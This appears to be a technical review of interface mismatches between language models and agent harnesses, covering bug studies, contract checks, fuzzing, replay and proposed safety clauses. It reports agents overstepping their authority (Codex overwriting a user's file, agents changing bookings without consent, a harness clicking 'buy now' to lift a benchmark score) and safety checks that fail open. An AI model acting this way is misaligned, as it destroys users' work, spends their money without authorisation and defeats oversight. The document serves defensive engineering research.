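|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model ignored an instruction | 67 | Silent error (54) | 11 | 22 |
| Unexpected tool argument | 62 | Crash and retry loop (19 each) | 22 | 5 |
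| Template conflict: the reply did not fit the parser's format | 49 | Crash (21) | 18 | 5 |
| The harness could not manage a valid action | 23 | Crash (13) | 2 | 0 |
| Fabricated statement | 20 | Silent error (18) | 1 | 5 |
| Empty response | 12 | Displayed error (5) | 1 | 1 |
| Context overflow | 11 | Crash (6) | 2 | 1 |
| Invented or wrong tool or argument name | 11 | Crash (6) | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 255 | Silent error (108) | 62 | 39 |

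Ignored instructions and fabricated statements account for 87 bugs, and 72 of these were silent. The output is usually well formed, so parsers and schema checks accept it. Most of the 87 are probably not contract mismatches, because the harness handled the model's text as written. Unexpected arguments, template conflicts and wrong names account for another 122 bugs. These are closer to contract mismatches, and code can detect many of them before a tool runs.

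An empty response can also cause a mismatch by leaving the model without an instruction the user gave. In Gemini CLI issue 7223, the model returned nothing, often after the harness had loaded many files at once. The harness then silently dropped the user's latest prompt and continued. If that prompt had been "leave the production database alone", later requests to the model would not have contained the restriction. A workaround now retries the request and shows an error if every attempt fails.

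Developers merged a harness fix for 62 of the 255 bugs and explicitly blamed the model for 39. They discussed another 116 without deciding where to fix them, and did not respond to the remaining 38. Users more often sought a fix in the harness. They wrote pull requests for 114 issues, of which developers merged 43, and complained about the model alone in only seven.

The attention rule exaggerates this preference for harness fixes. All 83 bugs from LangChain and CrewAI had a linked pull request because the sample excluded issues without one, including problems that users only described.

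Many of the merged fixes check a call before running it or make the parser more tolerant. Gemini CLI now rejects file-read requests with an undefined path. LangChain removes the label "SQLQuery:" when a model writes it before a database query. This repair is silent but safe because the label cannot be part of a valid query.

In 19 issues, users wanted a change to the harness and developers answered that the model had to improve. Codex issue 5807 is the most serious example, because the agent overwrote a user's changes to a file without permission. The user suggested that Codex record each file's version and check it before applying a patch. An OpenAI developer replied that the team had tried this and said, "This needs to be addressed at the model level."

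Code can test the precondition the user proposed, and similar conditions reduced unsafe actions in Wang's AFT-Bench tests. However, the developer had tried the idea in Codex and did not explain in the discussion what went wrong.

Such disputes are hard to settle partly because the model may not repeat the response that caused the failure. *AgentBug-Smith* (2026) is about automatically reproducing real harness bugs.

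### Four other bug studies from 2026

Four further studies cover a wider range of bugs, including many unrelated to model output. *When Agents Fail* (Islam, Ayon and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,268 posts and code snippets about agents that developers had built, and excludes the frameworks' own repositories. The other three studies mostly examine the frameworks. *Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short* (Zhu, Mu and colleagues, 2026) uses 5,669 bug reports from five frameworks. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) analyses 385 faults from 40 code repositories. *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (Zhang, Zhang and Tan, 2026) covers only bugs that developers had fixed, 409 in total.

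| Study | Crashes | Categories closest to a contract mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 28% | 62 unexpected arguments and 49 template conflicts, out of 255 |
| Islam and colleagues | 60.6% on Stack Overflow, 47.0% on GitHub | Parsing bugs: 3.6% on Stack Overflow, 0.5% on GitHub |
| Zhu and colleagues | 5.5% | Errors in parsing model output: 9.4% |
| Shah and colleagues | No single category | 101 data schema mismatches and 42 cases of model interface instability, out of 385 |
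| Zhang and colleagues | 54% | 48 model-related faults, out of 409 |

The reported share of crashes ranges from 5.5% to 60.6%, and much of the difference probably comes from definitions. Zhu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both studied LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, but reported 5.5% and 54% respectively. Zhang and colleagues count any exception as a crash or error. Zhu and colleagues reserve "crash" for a program that stops or loses its core function, and put 76% of bugs under "incorrect functionality", which covers any visible difference from the expected behaviour. Zhu and colleagues' percentages come from a sample of 250 reports for each framework. The five readers agreed only moderately on symptoms, with a kappa score of 0.60, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

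The categories closest to contract mismatches are no easier to compare. Some of the 101 data schema mismatches in Shah and colleagues' sample involve no model output. In one, the program MindsDB mishandled missing values in a table. Their category of model interface instability includes an AutoGen failure in a request that programmers, not the model, had written. The failure began when an update to OpenAI's client software stopped accepting a timeout setting.

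Of the faults studied, the 48 that Zhang and colleagues classed as model-related are the closest match to interface mismatches. In 25 of them, the framework sent a request that the model or its server could not handle properly. One Gemini Flash model, for example, followed only the last of several system messages, and AutoGen's developers fixed this by merging the messages for Gemini. In another 19, the framework mishandled the reply. For example, Qwen3 left the tool's name and identifier out of the later pieces of a streamed call, so LangChain could not join the pieces.

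Developers also test these faults less often, adding a test to 47% of their fixes in the layer that handles models and prompts, compared with 66% in the layer that coordinates agents. Tests that imitate a model's odd replies are harder to write. Zhang and colleagues then tried 35 of the bugs in other frameworks and found similar faults for 16 of them. They had chosen many of the 35 because those bugs involved features that the frameworks share, so the proportion among all bugs is probably lower.

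Islam and colleagues suggest that parsing bugs are rarer on GitHub than on Stack Overflow because they tend to occur when a developer is first building an agent. The developer may have fixed them by the time the code is on GitHub. A later change of model could bring them back.

The share of bugs attributed to API misuse depends on whose calls the researchers counted. Islam and colleagues attribute 14.5% of bugs on Stack Overflow and 11.6% on GitHub to API misuse, and Zhu and colleagues report 13.6%. Both groups mainly counted mistakes by developers who use a framework. Islam and colleagues cite comparable figures for other software, with 17.05% for open-source C programs and 9.78% for deep-learning compilers. Zhang and colleagues report only 3.9%, but they count calls that the framework makes incorrectly and put incompatibilities with models in a separate category. None of these percentages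 measures how often a model misuses a tool.

### Why template conflicts cluster in frameworks

Template conflicts account for 39 of the 83 bugs from LangChain and CrewAI but only 10 of the 172 from Codex and Gemini CLI. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because developers connect the frameworks to many models, whereas each coding harness and its default models come from the same company and use similar formats.

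Zhang and colleagues' results partly support this explanation. AutoGen accounts for 28 of the 48 model-related faults they found, and they attribute this share to the variety of models it supports. About 8% of the bugs they analysed for configuration triggers involved a specific combination of client software and model. But CrewAI also works with many models, and only one of its 77 bugs was a model-related fault.

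The age of the projects is another possible explanation. LangChain's issues, including the Flan-T5 error, go back to when agents read tool calls from labelled text. Codex and Gemini CLI appeared in 2025, when the major APIs already returned calls as structured data. Frameworks also let developers invent their own output formats, which creates more chances for conflict even with a single model.

The selection rule may also contribute. LangChain and CrewAI issues needed a linked pull request to be included. A parser that raises a clear error is relatively easy to repair, but vaguer complaints about a model's behaviour are less likely to lead to a pull request. Such complaints may therefore have been excluded from the framework samples but kept in those for Codex and Gemini CLI. This would increase the share of template conflicts in the framework samples even if these conflicts were equally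 common in all the projects.

The bug counts are not enough to separate these explanations. Comparing recent LangChain issues by model, only for agents that use structured calls, would remove the effect of age and some of the effect of custom formats. Wang and Sang's adapter experiment gives stronger evidence that the pairing of model and parser matters, but it does not show how much of the cluster of framework bugs comes from bad pairings.

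### Code smells in model calls

A harness can also start using a different model without any change to its own code. If a program requests "gpt-4o" instead of a dated version such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20", the provider can change which version answers. *LLM Code Smells* (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2026) lists requesting a model without a dated version as one of nine code smells, which are habits that make software worse without necessarily causing a bug. Two others can also contribute to mismatches: expecting structured data from a model without enforcing a schema, and leaving token limits, timeouts and retries unset.

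An automatic tool found at least one code smell in 73.5% of 692 open-source projects. An earlier version of the work, *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues, 2025), found smells in 60.5% of 200 projects. The earlier version used a different sample and listed only five smells, so the increase does not show that code became worse.

The 73.5% figure is also a poor estimate of how many projects are at risk of a mismatch. A project counts if it leaves the temperature setting, which controls how random the output is, unset, and Chenail-Larcher and colleagues acknowledge that some newer models no longer accept this setting. The tool misses about 28% of smells, and about 9% of its detections are wrong. Even a correct detection identifies a coding practice, whereas the bug studies count failures that someone noticed.

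### Unsafe actions in the bug counts

None of these studies records whether an action went beyond what the user had authorised. Their categories describe what went wrong in the software, so one category can include both harmless and harmful failures. For example, Chen and colleagues put two failures to follow instructions in the same category. In Codex issue 5807, the agent overwrote a user's work, while in LangChain issue 11408, a model wrote "Not relevant (NO)" instead of a plain NO.

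The samples may also miss many unsafe actions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a collection of fixed bugs leaves out silent and unreported failures. Chen and colleagues excluded Claude Code because they thought too little of its code and development records was public, although it was involved in several of the best-known deletions and invented approvals. Users described many of those incidents on social media or personal websites, which none of the five 2026 bug studies searched.

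## Methods for checking contracts

If a contract is written down, engineers can look for violations directly instead of waiting for bug reports, either before an agent runs or while it does. One contract is enough to compare the methods: a harness writes a file only from a complete, schema-valid call made in the current turn, meaning in the reply to its latest request. In pseudocode:

```
write_file(call, reply, request):
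    require complete(reply)                    # known stop reason, no open string or brace
    require fits_schema(call.raw_arguments)    # as received, before any repair
    require reply.answers == request.id        # from the current turn
    save call.content at call.path
    ensure  contents(call.path) == call.content
    ensure  no other file has changed
```

Three failures from earlier sections make useful test cases:

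- **Truncated file:** the server reports `stop` for a reply that hit the token limit, and a repair library closes the open string.
- **Stale call:** the harness retries after a truncated reply without clearing its list of pending calls, then runs the calls from both attempts.
- **Quoted call:** the parser returns a sample call that the model was only describing.

*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case close to a quoted call. The coding agent CodeWhale runs part of a reply as Python if the reply contains a certain marker. In one test, the model refused a request but mentioned the marker in its refusal, and CodeWhale ran two fragments of the explanation as code.

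### Checks while the agent runs

According to *Contracts in the Wild* (Dietrich, Pearce and colleagues, 2017), a runtime check consists of a condition, an action to take if the condition fails, and optionally a message. In the file contract, the conditions are the `require` and `ensure` lines, the action is to refuse the write, and the message describes what the model should correct.

These checks catch the truncated file only if the harness runs them before the repair library. A check on the raw arguments detects the unclosed string and rejects the call, but after the repair the arguments are valid JSON, so the same check lets the partial file through. The postcondition doesn't help, because it compares the file with the shortened argument, and the two match.

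The turn condition catches the stale call, but none of the conditions catch the quoted call, because it is complete, fits the schema and belongs to the current reply.

A runtime check works regardless of why the model wrote a bad call. However, *Bounded Loops* (2026) points out that such a check covers only the run it observes, and that the check itself needs testing. Runtime checks can also raise false alarms when the process they check is random. In *Design by Contract for Deep Learning APIs* (2023), Ahmed, Imtiaz and colleagues added 15 contracts to Keras, a library for training neural networks. The contracts found the bugs in 259 of 272 faulty programs, but also flagged 18 of 257 correct ones because training results vary from run to run. The file contract avoids this problem because its conditions concern a single call that the harness already has.

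### Finding missing checks in the code

A check protects only the paths through the program that contain it. The coding agent SWE-agent, for example, enforces a limit of one action per reply, but only when the model uses structured function calls. Static analysis examines code without running it, so it can follow paths that tests rarely reach. An analyser could trace every route from a model's reply to `write_file` and report any that skips the completeness check or repairs the arguments first. It could also find that the retry path never clears the pending calls. It could not detect that a server reports the wrong stop reason, because the fault is outside the harness's code.

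A missing check leaves no trace in the code, so an analyser has to know which checks should be there. Weng and colleagues addressed this problem in a study of 496 places where 40 popular open-source agents call a model and act on its reply. One AI agent described what each call had to achieve, leaving out how the program checked it. A second agent, which never saw the code, used that description to derive the conditions the call needed. A third listed the checks the code contained, and a fourth compared the two lists. Human reviewers checked either all of the results or a sample at every step.

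The program had code checks both before and after the model call at 82% of these places, but only 5.3% met all the conditions they needed. For conditions on the model's reply, 72% had a gap. Programs often checked that a reply parsed but not that the proposed action was one the model had been offered. The list of needed conditions is a reconstruction, and other analysts might have drawn up a somewhat different one.

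The researchers manually screened the 1,697 gaps and ruled out 83% as threats. After further analysis, they grouped the gaps that mattered into 60 faults and triggered 38 of them at run time. Small code changes then blocked the original bad input in all 38 cases.

Some checks approve calls that they failed to evaluate. Gemini CLI has an optional safeguard that uses a model to judge whether a proposed tool call complies with a security policy. If the reply is empty or unreadable, or the request fails, the safeguard allows the call. Five of its six possible outcomes are approvals. Two later safeguards would block the call if the policy check raised an error, but it returns an ordinary approval instead. A `complete` function in the file contract would make the same mistake if it returned true whenever it couldn't read the stop reason.

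### Naming the party at fault

When a contract check on a simple function fails, the bug to fix is in the caller if the check was a precondition and in the function if it was a postcondition. Findler and Felleisen (2002), in *Contracts for Higher-Order Functions*, extended this rule to functions that take other functions as input.

In their example, a function g receives a function f, which accepts only numbers above 9 and must return a number from 0 to 99. No checker can establish in advance that f will always return a number in that range, so the checker waits until g calls f. If g passes 0 to f, g is at fault. If g passes 10 and f returns −10, g's caller is at fault for supplying f. In general, the checker counts the arrows in the contract that have the condition on their left. The function with the contract is responsible for the condition if the count is even, and its caller is responsible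 if the count is odd.

A harness gives tools to a model in much the same way, and the rule carries over:

```
model : (valid_call → true_result) → final_reply
```

Here `valid_call` is to the left of two arrows, so the model is responsible for it. `true_result` is to the left of one arrow, so the harness, which called the model and supplied the tool, must report truthfully what the tool did.

Agents complicate this because the serving stack sits between the model and the harness. If the only check is at the file tool, the harness will blame the model for every bad call. Checking at each boundary gives a better answer:

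| Boundary | Violation | Party at fault | Useful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model to serving stack | The call has a field that the schema does not allow | Model | Return the error so that the model can try again |
| Serving stack to harness | The server reports `stop` for a truncated reply | Serving stack | Raise the token limit, and report the fault to the host |
| Harness to tool | The harness runs a call from an earlier attempt | Harness | Stop, and fix the harness |

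To identify which component is at fault this way, the harness has to keep the raw output and the server's report. When opencode misdiagnosed a failure, it hid the truncation from the model, so the model kept sending the same oversized file.

Blame is meant to help programmers find bugs. *Does Blame Shifting Work?* (Lazarek, King and colleagues, 2020) tested whether it does and concluded that it mostly works. But a checker can assign blame only for what the contract specifies. If the contract doesn't specify whose rules for quotation marks apply to a shell command, no checker can determine which side misused them. In the quoted-call case, a checker can't blame either side if the contract covers only the form of the call.

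### Rules about the order of events

Some contracts concern a sequence of events rather than a single call. Typestate is a technique from programming languages that makes the operations available on an object depend on its current state. Session types do something similar for a conversation, by setting out which party may send which message next. For file writes, a simple version is a machine with two states:

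| State | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | A truncated reply arrives | Waiting, after the harness discards the reply's calls |
| Waiting | A complete reply with calls arrives | Ready |
| Ready | `write_file` runs | Ready |
| Ready | The harness sends its next request | Waiting |

The state machine allows `write_file` only in the ready state, which prevents the harness from running a call while it waits for a retry. However, if the harness fails to discard the old calls, it can still run them once the new reply arrives, because the machine is then in the ready state. To catch the stale call, the machine must also track which reply it is handling. It misses the truncated file whenever it relies on the server's report that the reply was complete.

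*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) enforces such protocols by offering the model only the tools that are legal in the current state. Sikaroudi tested this on 50 simulated airline tasks in which the agent must get an explicit "yes" before it changes a booking. The simulated customers were told to answer the first request for confirmation with "just do it and stop asking". A standard agent made unconfirmed changes in 13 of 50 tasks with GPT-4.1 and in 29 of 128 runs with Claude Haiku 5.5. The Concordat agent made none. It succeeded in 22 tasks with GPT-4.1, against 20 for the standard agent, and in 105 runs with Haiku, against 112. Neither difference in success rate was statistically significant.

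The count of zero violations is weaker evidence than it seems, because the protocol and the scoring both detected a "yes" by searching for the word. Both would have counted "Yes, but not that one" as consent. The violations by the standard agent are stronger evidence, since Sikaroudi read the customer messages that preceded 49 of the changes and found that nearly all were plainly not consent. Withholding tools also had a side effect in the first live run, where the model treated an earlier result as unreliable because the tool that had produced it was no longer on its list.

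*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) combines rules about order with a form of blame. Each contract pairs an assumption about the agent's surroundings with a guarantee that the agent must keep, and reports show which of the two failed. The paper's system, ContrAgent, turns contracts into state machines that check each tool call before it runs. These state machines can compare a field in a call with a stored value, as the stale-call check requires.

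The ContrAgent evaluation used Gemini 2.5 Flash on customer-service tasks in seven domains. Success is the share of permitted tasks that the agent completed, and safety is the share of forbidden tasks that it did not carry out.

| Method | Success | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| A second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

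With a weaker model, safety fell to 45% under prompted rules but stayed at 98% with ContrAgent. ContrAgent's success rate fell to 68% because the weaker model completed fewer tasks. Two of the three researchers are affiliated with Sponsio Labs, the company whose software they built on.

ContrAgent relies on the harness to report events correctly. If a parser turns a quoted call into a real one, ContrAgent treats it as an ordinary call. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) checks earlier, applying rules about order while the model is generating a call. According to Xiao and colleagues, this requires control over individual tokens, which a harness using a closed model's API usually lacks.

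### Testing every model and host

A conformance test sends prepared requests to a model on a particular host and compares the replies with the contract. Two such tests for the file contract would be:

- Ask for a 500-line file with a limit of 200 tokens. The stop reason must be `length` or the API's equivalent.
- Ask what a call to `write_file` looks like, and tell the model not to make one. The reply must contain no structured call.

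The first test can expose the false `stop` behind the truncated file, and the second can expose a parser that runs quoted calls. If the second test returns a structured call, the tester needs the raw output to tell whether the parser misread a quoted example or the model made a call against instructions. Neither test can find the stale call, because that fault is in the harness. To find it, the tester must run the harness against a simulated server that truncates one reply and completes the next.

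Each result applies only to the combination of model and host that produced it. Five models on six hosts make 30 combinations, and any of them can change when the host updates its server. Moonshot's K2 Vendor Verifier covers many hosts, but only for Kimi models. Xiao and colleagues applied one set of contracts to recorded runs from 23 models. The contracts wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of safe runs for 19 of the models, and 4.5% for the worst. They caught between 55% and 100% of unsafe runs, depending on the model. No public test suite seems to apply one contract to many models on many hosts.

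### Replaying recorded outputs

Replay feeds stored model outputs through a parser or harness with the tools disconnected. It calls no model and gives the same result every time, so developers can run it after every change. Replaying the truncated reply would show whether a new version still saves half a file. Wang and Sang used replay to rule out a broken parser.

Replaying stored model outputs through a new harness does not show what the model would have done after a new check blocked a call. If the new harness also changes the prompt, the model might never have written those outputs.

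*Adapting the Interface, Not the Model* (Xu, Wen and Li, 2026) uses replay as one step in improving a harness automatically. Its system, LIFE-HARNESS, keeps the model fixed and changes four parts of the harness: the tool descriptions, a library of advice for common tasks, the checks on actions before they run, and the detection of loops. GPT-5.5 reads records of failed training tasks and proposes changes. Each proposal must first pass interface checks and a replay of training records, with up to three attempts at repair. The system then tests the changed harness and the current one on the same batch of tasks, and keeps the change only if accuracy rises.

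Xu and colleagues developed the harnesses with the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct. On four environments from the benchmark AgentBench, the model's average accuracy rose from 27.9% to 59.5% on tasks the system had not seen. They then reused the harnesses with 17 other open-weight models. Accuracy improved in 132 of the 144 combinations of 18 models and eight environments. Three frontier models gained less, between 2.8 and 4.4 percentage points on average. On the airline tasks, removing the checks on actions reduced the small model's accuracy by 61.7% in relative terms.

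These results show that fixing an interface can help many models at once, but not that the new harnesses are safer. The selection rule counts only accuracy, and a harness can raise accuracy by overriding the model. In a simulated online shop, one of the harnesses clicks "buy now" itself when the agent has almost run out of steps, if the button is visible and the required options are selected. This improves a benchmark score, but with a real payment card it could be an unauthorised purchase. A version of the file contract for purchases would forbid the click, because no reply from the model in that turn contains the call.

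### Fuzzing

Fuzzing runs a program on large numbers of unusual inputs to see whether any break it. It works well for testing the file contract. A tester can take a valid reply of 8,000 characters, make a shortened copy ending at each character, and pass every copy through the parser, the repair library and the checks, with a dummy in place of `write_file`. If the dummy receives a call with shortened arguments, the harness has broken the contract. This test would find the truncated file within minutes, without a model. The tester can also place the same call inside code blocks, quotations and reasoning to check whether the harness runs quoted calls. Fuzzing is less likely to catch problems with formats that nobody thought to include, such as one that a future model will use.

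*LogicHunter* (Long, Zhao and Wang, 2026) applied fuzzing to the frameworks LangChain, LlamaIndex and CrewAI. Random inputs work badly because the frameworks reject most of them before any interesting code runs. LogicHunter instead has a language model write tests from the frameworks' type declarations, documentation and examples from real projects. It then varies the tests to try unusual but permitted inputs, and adds probes, which are assertions about what should happen. One probe inserted the same fact into a LlamaIndex store twice and checked that the store contained it only once. The store contained it twice because the code compared a list with a tuple, which are never equal.

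LogicHunter found 40 previously unknown bugs, of which developers confirmed 30 and fixed 26. None of the four existing tools that Long and colleagues tried reported a bug under its own rules. But only four of the 40 bugs were in the code that parses tool calls and other outputs. LogicHunter also tests framework code rather than live model replies, so it would not reveal that a particular model has begun to write calls in a new way.

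### Silent errors have no ready test

Crashes are easy to notice, but 32 of LogicHunter's 40 bugs were silent. To recognise a silent error, a tester needs a test oracle, which is an independent way to determine the correct result. The file contract serves as an oracle for the truncated file and the stale call, but not for a complete, valid and current call that overwrites the wrong file.

Checking the final outcome is not enough either. In Sikaroudi's first test with Haiku under pressure, the standard agent changed bookings without consent in 13 tasks, and the benchmark still gave full marks in eight of them because the final booking was correct.

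LogicHunter uses an AI agent as its oracle. The agent reads the documentation and source code, runs experiments, and reports a bug only if four separate sessions agree. Long and colleagues evaluated it on 1,000 failed tests in which human reviewers had found 28 real bugs. On average, 91% of its reports were correct and it found 72% of the bugs. About 29% of a plain GPT-5.2 judge's reports were correct. LogicHunter's oracle also found 61% of 31 other bugs that developers had already fixed.

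Even these figures cover only failed tests. LogicHunter discards passing tests, so a silent error that no probe checks for never reaches the oracle.

### What a clean test run proves

A model's output is random, so a test that passes once may fail later with the same request. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) gives this as one reason classic contracts do not transfer directly to agents, and instead uses contracts that hold with a certain probability.

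Suppose that each call breaks the contract with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n trials are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean run, at 95% confidence, is the p that makes this chance 5%:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n
```

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 10,000 calls |
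|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 99 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 0.1%. At that rate, a session with 500 calls has a 39% chance of at least one failure. Testing 30 combinations of model and host to this standard would take 90,000 trials, and a new server version could require repeating them. The 0.1% bound also assumes that the trials resemble real use, so it doesn't apply when an attacker searches for an input that fails.

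A runtime check does not depend on this bound. If the harness refuses every call with an unclosed string, such calls cannot affect the user's files, however often the model writes them. Repeated tests are most important for faults that no check in the harness can detect, such as a quoted call that the parser has already turned into a real one.

Short tests can also miss a fault completely. The invented fields in Pi appeared in one user's session but not in a fresh request. Thousands of fresh requests might have shown no fault, but the resulting bound on the fault rate would have held only for fresh requests. GLM-5.1's misplaced calls appeared only in long prompts, and Claude Code's lost reasoning only in sessions that had been idle.

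Testers can look for interface mismatches by stopping recordings of long sessions just before a tool call and having the model generate the next step many times. The recordings should include compacted conversations, failed calls and resumed sessions. The number of different sessions matters more than the number of samples, because 3,000 continuations of one session give a good estimate of how often faults occur in that session but little information about any other.

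## What a model-agnostic harness contract would require

For safety purposes, a harness is model-agnostic if replacing the model does not expand what the harness may do. The new model may be worse at the job or choose more reckless actions among those allowed, but a difference in how it writes its calls should not give it new permissions or trigger actions it never requested.

The notation for mismatches can express this, with M(x) for the requested action, H(x) for the executed one and E for an action's effects. Let P be the set of effects that the harness permits through its sandbox, its list of tools and the user's approvals. Then, for every model m and every output x of that model:

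```
H(x) = M_m(x)   or   H(x) = a reported refusal
E(H(x)) ⊆ P,    where P does not depend on m
```

M needs the subscript because the same text can be a call from one model and prose from another. The first line rules out mismatches, and the second keeps the permissions fixed.

The requirement achieves little when the permissions P are very wide. A harness in full-access mode will run any shell command, so a new model cannot widen the harness's permissions, and the requirement does not prevent the harness from running `rm -rf ~/` if a model writes it.

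### Eight clauses

The requirement can be broken down into eight clauses. They are a synthesis of the failures in earlier sections, not a published standard.

1. The serving stack marks calls off from text. It recognises a call by its control tokens and delivers it in a separate field, and the harness runs nothing that it finds in prose. A parser that accepts any well-formed JSON can run a call that the model was only quoting.
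2. The harness runs only complete calls. It looks for an unclosed string or brace itself, because a server may report a normal ending for a truncated reply, as Alibaba's sometimes did.
3. No repair changes a call's meaning. The harness may accept old_str for old_string, which has only one plausible reading, but it refuses a call whose missing or unknown argument could matter. CrewAI once filled in a missing coworker's name with an empty value and ran the tool.
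4. Authority comes from a message's source, not its wording. The harness records what produced each message, and only a keystroke or click counts as approval. Claude Code used to treat messages from scheduled tasks as keyboard input, so a reminder could approve a pending action.
5. The harness fails closed on an unknown stop reason. Gemini 4 introduced a new one, `CONTINUATION`, and code that treats unfamiliar values as a normal ending would accept the partial reply as a whole one.
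6. Every tool has a label for its effects, which shows whether it only reads, makes changes that someone can undo, or makes changes that nobody can. Qwen Code and BitFun sorted truncated calls by the tool's name instead, and arrived at nearly opposite rules.
7. The harness reports an uncertain outcome as uncertain. After a timeout, a payment may or may not have gone through, and a message that calls it cancelled invites a second charge.
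8. Each side declares its version, and the operator repeats the conformance tests when the model, host or parser changes. In Wang and Sang's tests, Qwen2.5-Coder's calls went unrecognised until both the template and the parser matched the model.

A harness author can implement six of these clauses alone, treating any unlabeled outside tool as dangerous. The other two require the host to separate calls from text and disclose what it is running.

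The evidence for the clauses is uneven. False stop reasons and mislabelled messages have been found in real software, while the evidence for double payments and agents executing quoted text comes mostly from simulations and laboratory tests.

### What existing standards cover

Three existing standards apply at different points in the loop, so one agent could use all of them. Harmony governs the text that passes between a gpt-oss model and its serving stack. Open Responses' *Specification* defines an API between the serving stack and the harness. It is based on OpenAI's Responses API but meant for any provider, and its current schema is dated 24 April (Open Responses, 2026). The Model Context Protocol (MCP) mainly governs how a harness finds and calls tools on outside servers. *Key Changes* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes its 28 July revision.

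| Clause | Harmony | Open Responses | MCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls marked off from text | Yes, by control tokens | Yes, as a separate type of item | Outside its scope |
| Only complete calls run | Partly: a finished call has its own end marker | Partly: the server must label a truncated item | Outside its scope |
| No meaning-changing repair | No | No | Partly: tools publish schemas to check against |
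| Authority from the source | Partly: ranked roles | Partly: roles | Partly: a server requests further input in a separate field |
| Unknown stop reasons fail closed | No | Partly: a fixed set of states | No: if an older server gives no result type, the result counts as complete |
| Tools labelled by effect | No | No | Partly: labels are hints |
| Uncertain outcomes reported | No | No | Partly: an optional extension lets the harness ask about a call |
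| Versions declared and rechecked | No | Partly: a dated schema | Partly: every request states the protocol's version, but not the model's |

Open Responses has the clearest rule on truncation. If the model runs out of tokens in the middle of an item, the server must mark the item "incomplete", send no further items, and mark the whole response "incomplete". A harness can then discard a truncated tool call, but only if it checks the label.

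The label "completed" is less clear because it can mean either that the model has finished writing an item or that a tool call has succeeded. The specification's own sample call has no status. A harness that confused the two meanings could record a payment as made before sending it.

MCP is the only one of the three with labels for a tool's effects. Annotations added in March 2025 let a server describe a tool as read-only or destructive (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The protocol's blog calls them hints. The server's author writes them, so a harness can safely add a check because of a label, but it shouldn't drop a check because an unfamiliar server describes its tool as read-only.

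The July revision may have worsened the problem of uncertain outcomes. Earlier versions allowed a client to resume a broken response stream. Now a broken stream loses the request, and the client must send it again with a new identifier. If the lost request was a charge that went through, the customer may pay twice, unless the tool accepts an idempotency key among its arguments. The optional Tasks extension can help by letting a server return a handle that the harness can use to check on the call later, but only if the handle arrives before the connection breaks.

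### The argument for one contract

The idea that one contract could serve every model, with a small adapter for each, depends on four premises:

1. Models differ only in how they encode their requests.
2. Adapters can translate between the encodings without loss.
3. Models perform as well behind an adapter as in a harness built for them.
4. Tests can confirm that a new model and its adapter meet the contract.

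Amazon's Simple Strands Agent is the most extensive attempt at such a design. An adapter for each provider's API converts replies into a common set of events, including text, reasoning, tool requests, stop reasons and errors. The loop is the same for every model, and Gupta and colleagues ran 38 models from seven families through it. The Strands Agents project page advertises the harness as "model-agnostic", but Amazon Science describes effective agent design as "not entirely model agnostic".

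### Differences beyond encoding

The harness's own settings show that the first premise is false as it stands. GPT models work best with a command called apply_patch, which takes a set of changes in a special format. Grok 4.20 did poorly with a single tool for viewing and editing files, so the researchers gave it separate ones. It also had trouble telling line numbers from the text of a file, so they turned the numbers off. Gupta and colleagues attribute these differences to training.

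A harness may be able to apply the same rules for refusing actions to every model, even though models differ in how they request them. For example, the editing tool for Grok refuses ambiguous replacements, and Grok's separate tool for creating files fails if the file already exists. Neither rule depends on how Grok formats a request.

Amazon's file-reading tool also accepts the various names Grok uses for the line range, such as lineStart and from_line. The tool looks for any parameter name that fits a pattern and infers the range. This is silent repair, but a wrong guess only returns the wrong lines. In a tool that deletes lines, the same guess could destroy work. If tools were labeled by their effects, a harness could accept such variations in tools that only read and reject them in the others.

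### What adapters lose

Adapters already lose information when they translate tool definitions. *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists rules that conflict between providers. OpenAI restricts the characters in a function's name, and Gemini rejects the schema keyword `additionalProperties`. Developers use that keyword to forbid fields the schema doesn't list, so an adapter that deletes it for Gemini also removes the prohibition.

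MCP's July revision has made this problem harder to avoid because it lets a tool's schema use any keyword in the 2020 version of JSON Schema, including the numeric limits that Anthropic's strict mode rejects. An adapter has to remove those limits before it can use strict mode, so the harness must check the model's call against the original schema.

Translation in the other direction, from the model's output to the API, can also go wrong. Amazon's first results for gpt-oss-120b were far below OpenAI's published score, and Gupta and colleagues traced the problem to Harmony:

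1. The model occasionally misplaced a control token, and the server returned calls with no arguments or with markup in the tool's name.
2. The harness rejected the call, and the model, which could not see the stray token, concluded that it had misused the tool.
3. For the next turn, the server rebuilt the conversation from the JSON instead of reusing the original tokens. The stray token was now ordinary text, so the original output was lost.

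In one run, the model twice failed to open a file this way and then stopped trying. A cache mismatch led the researchers to the fault. A server normally reuses its work on the earlier part of a conversation, but the rebuilt text no longer matched what the server had stored.

The repaired server returns an explicit error for a malformed reply, and the harness requests a new reply before the bad call enters the conversation. The model's score on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, rose from 42% to 64.64%, compared with a published score of 62%. The fault reduced performance rather than safety because the harness rejected the malformed calls.

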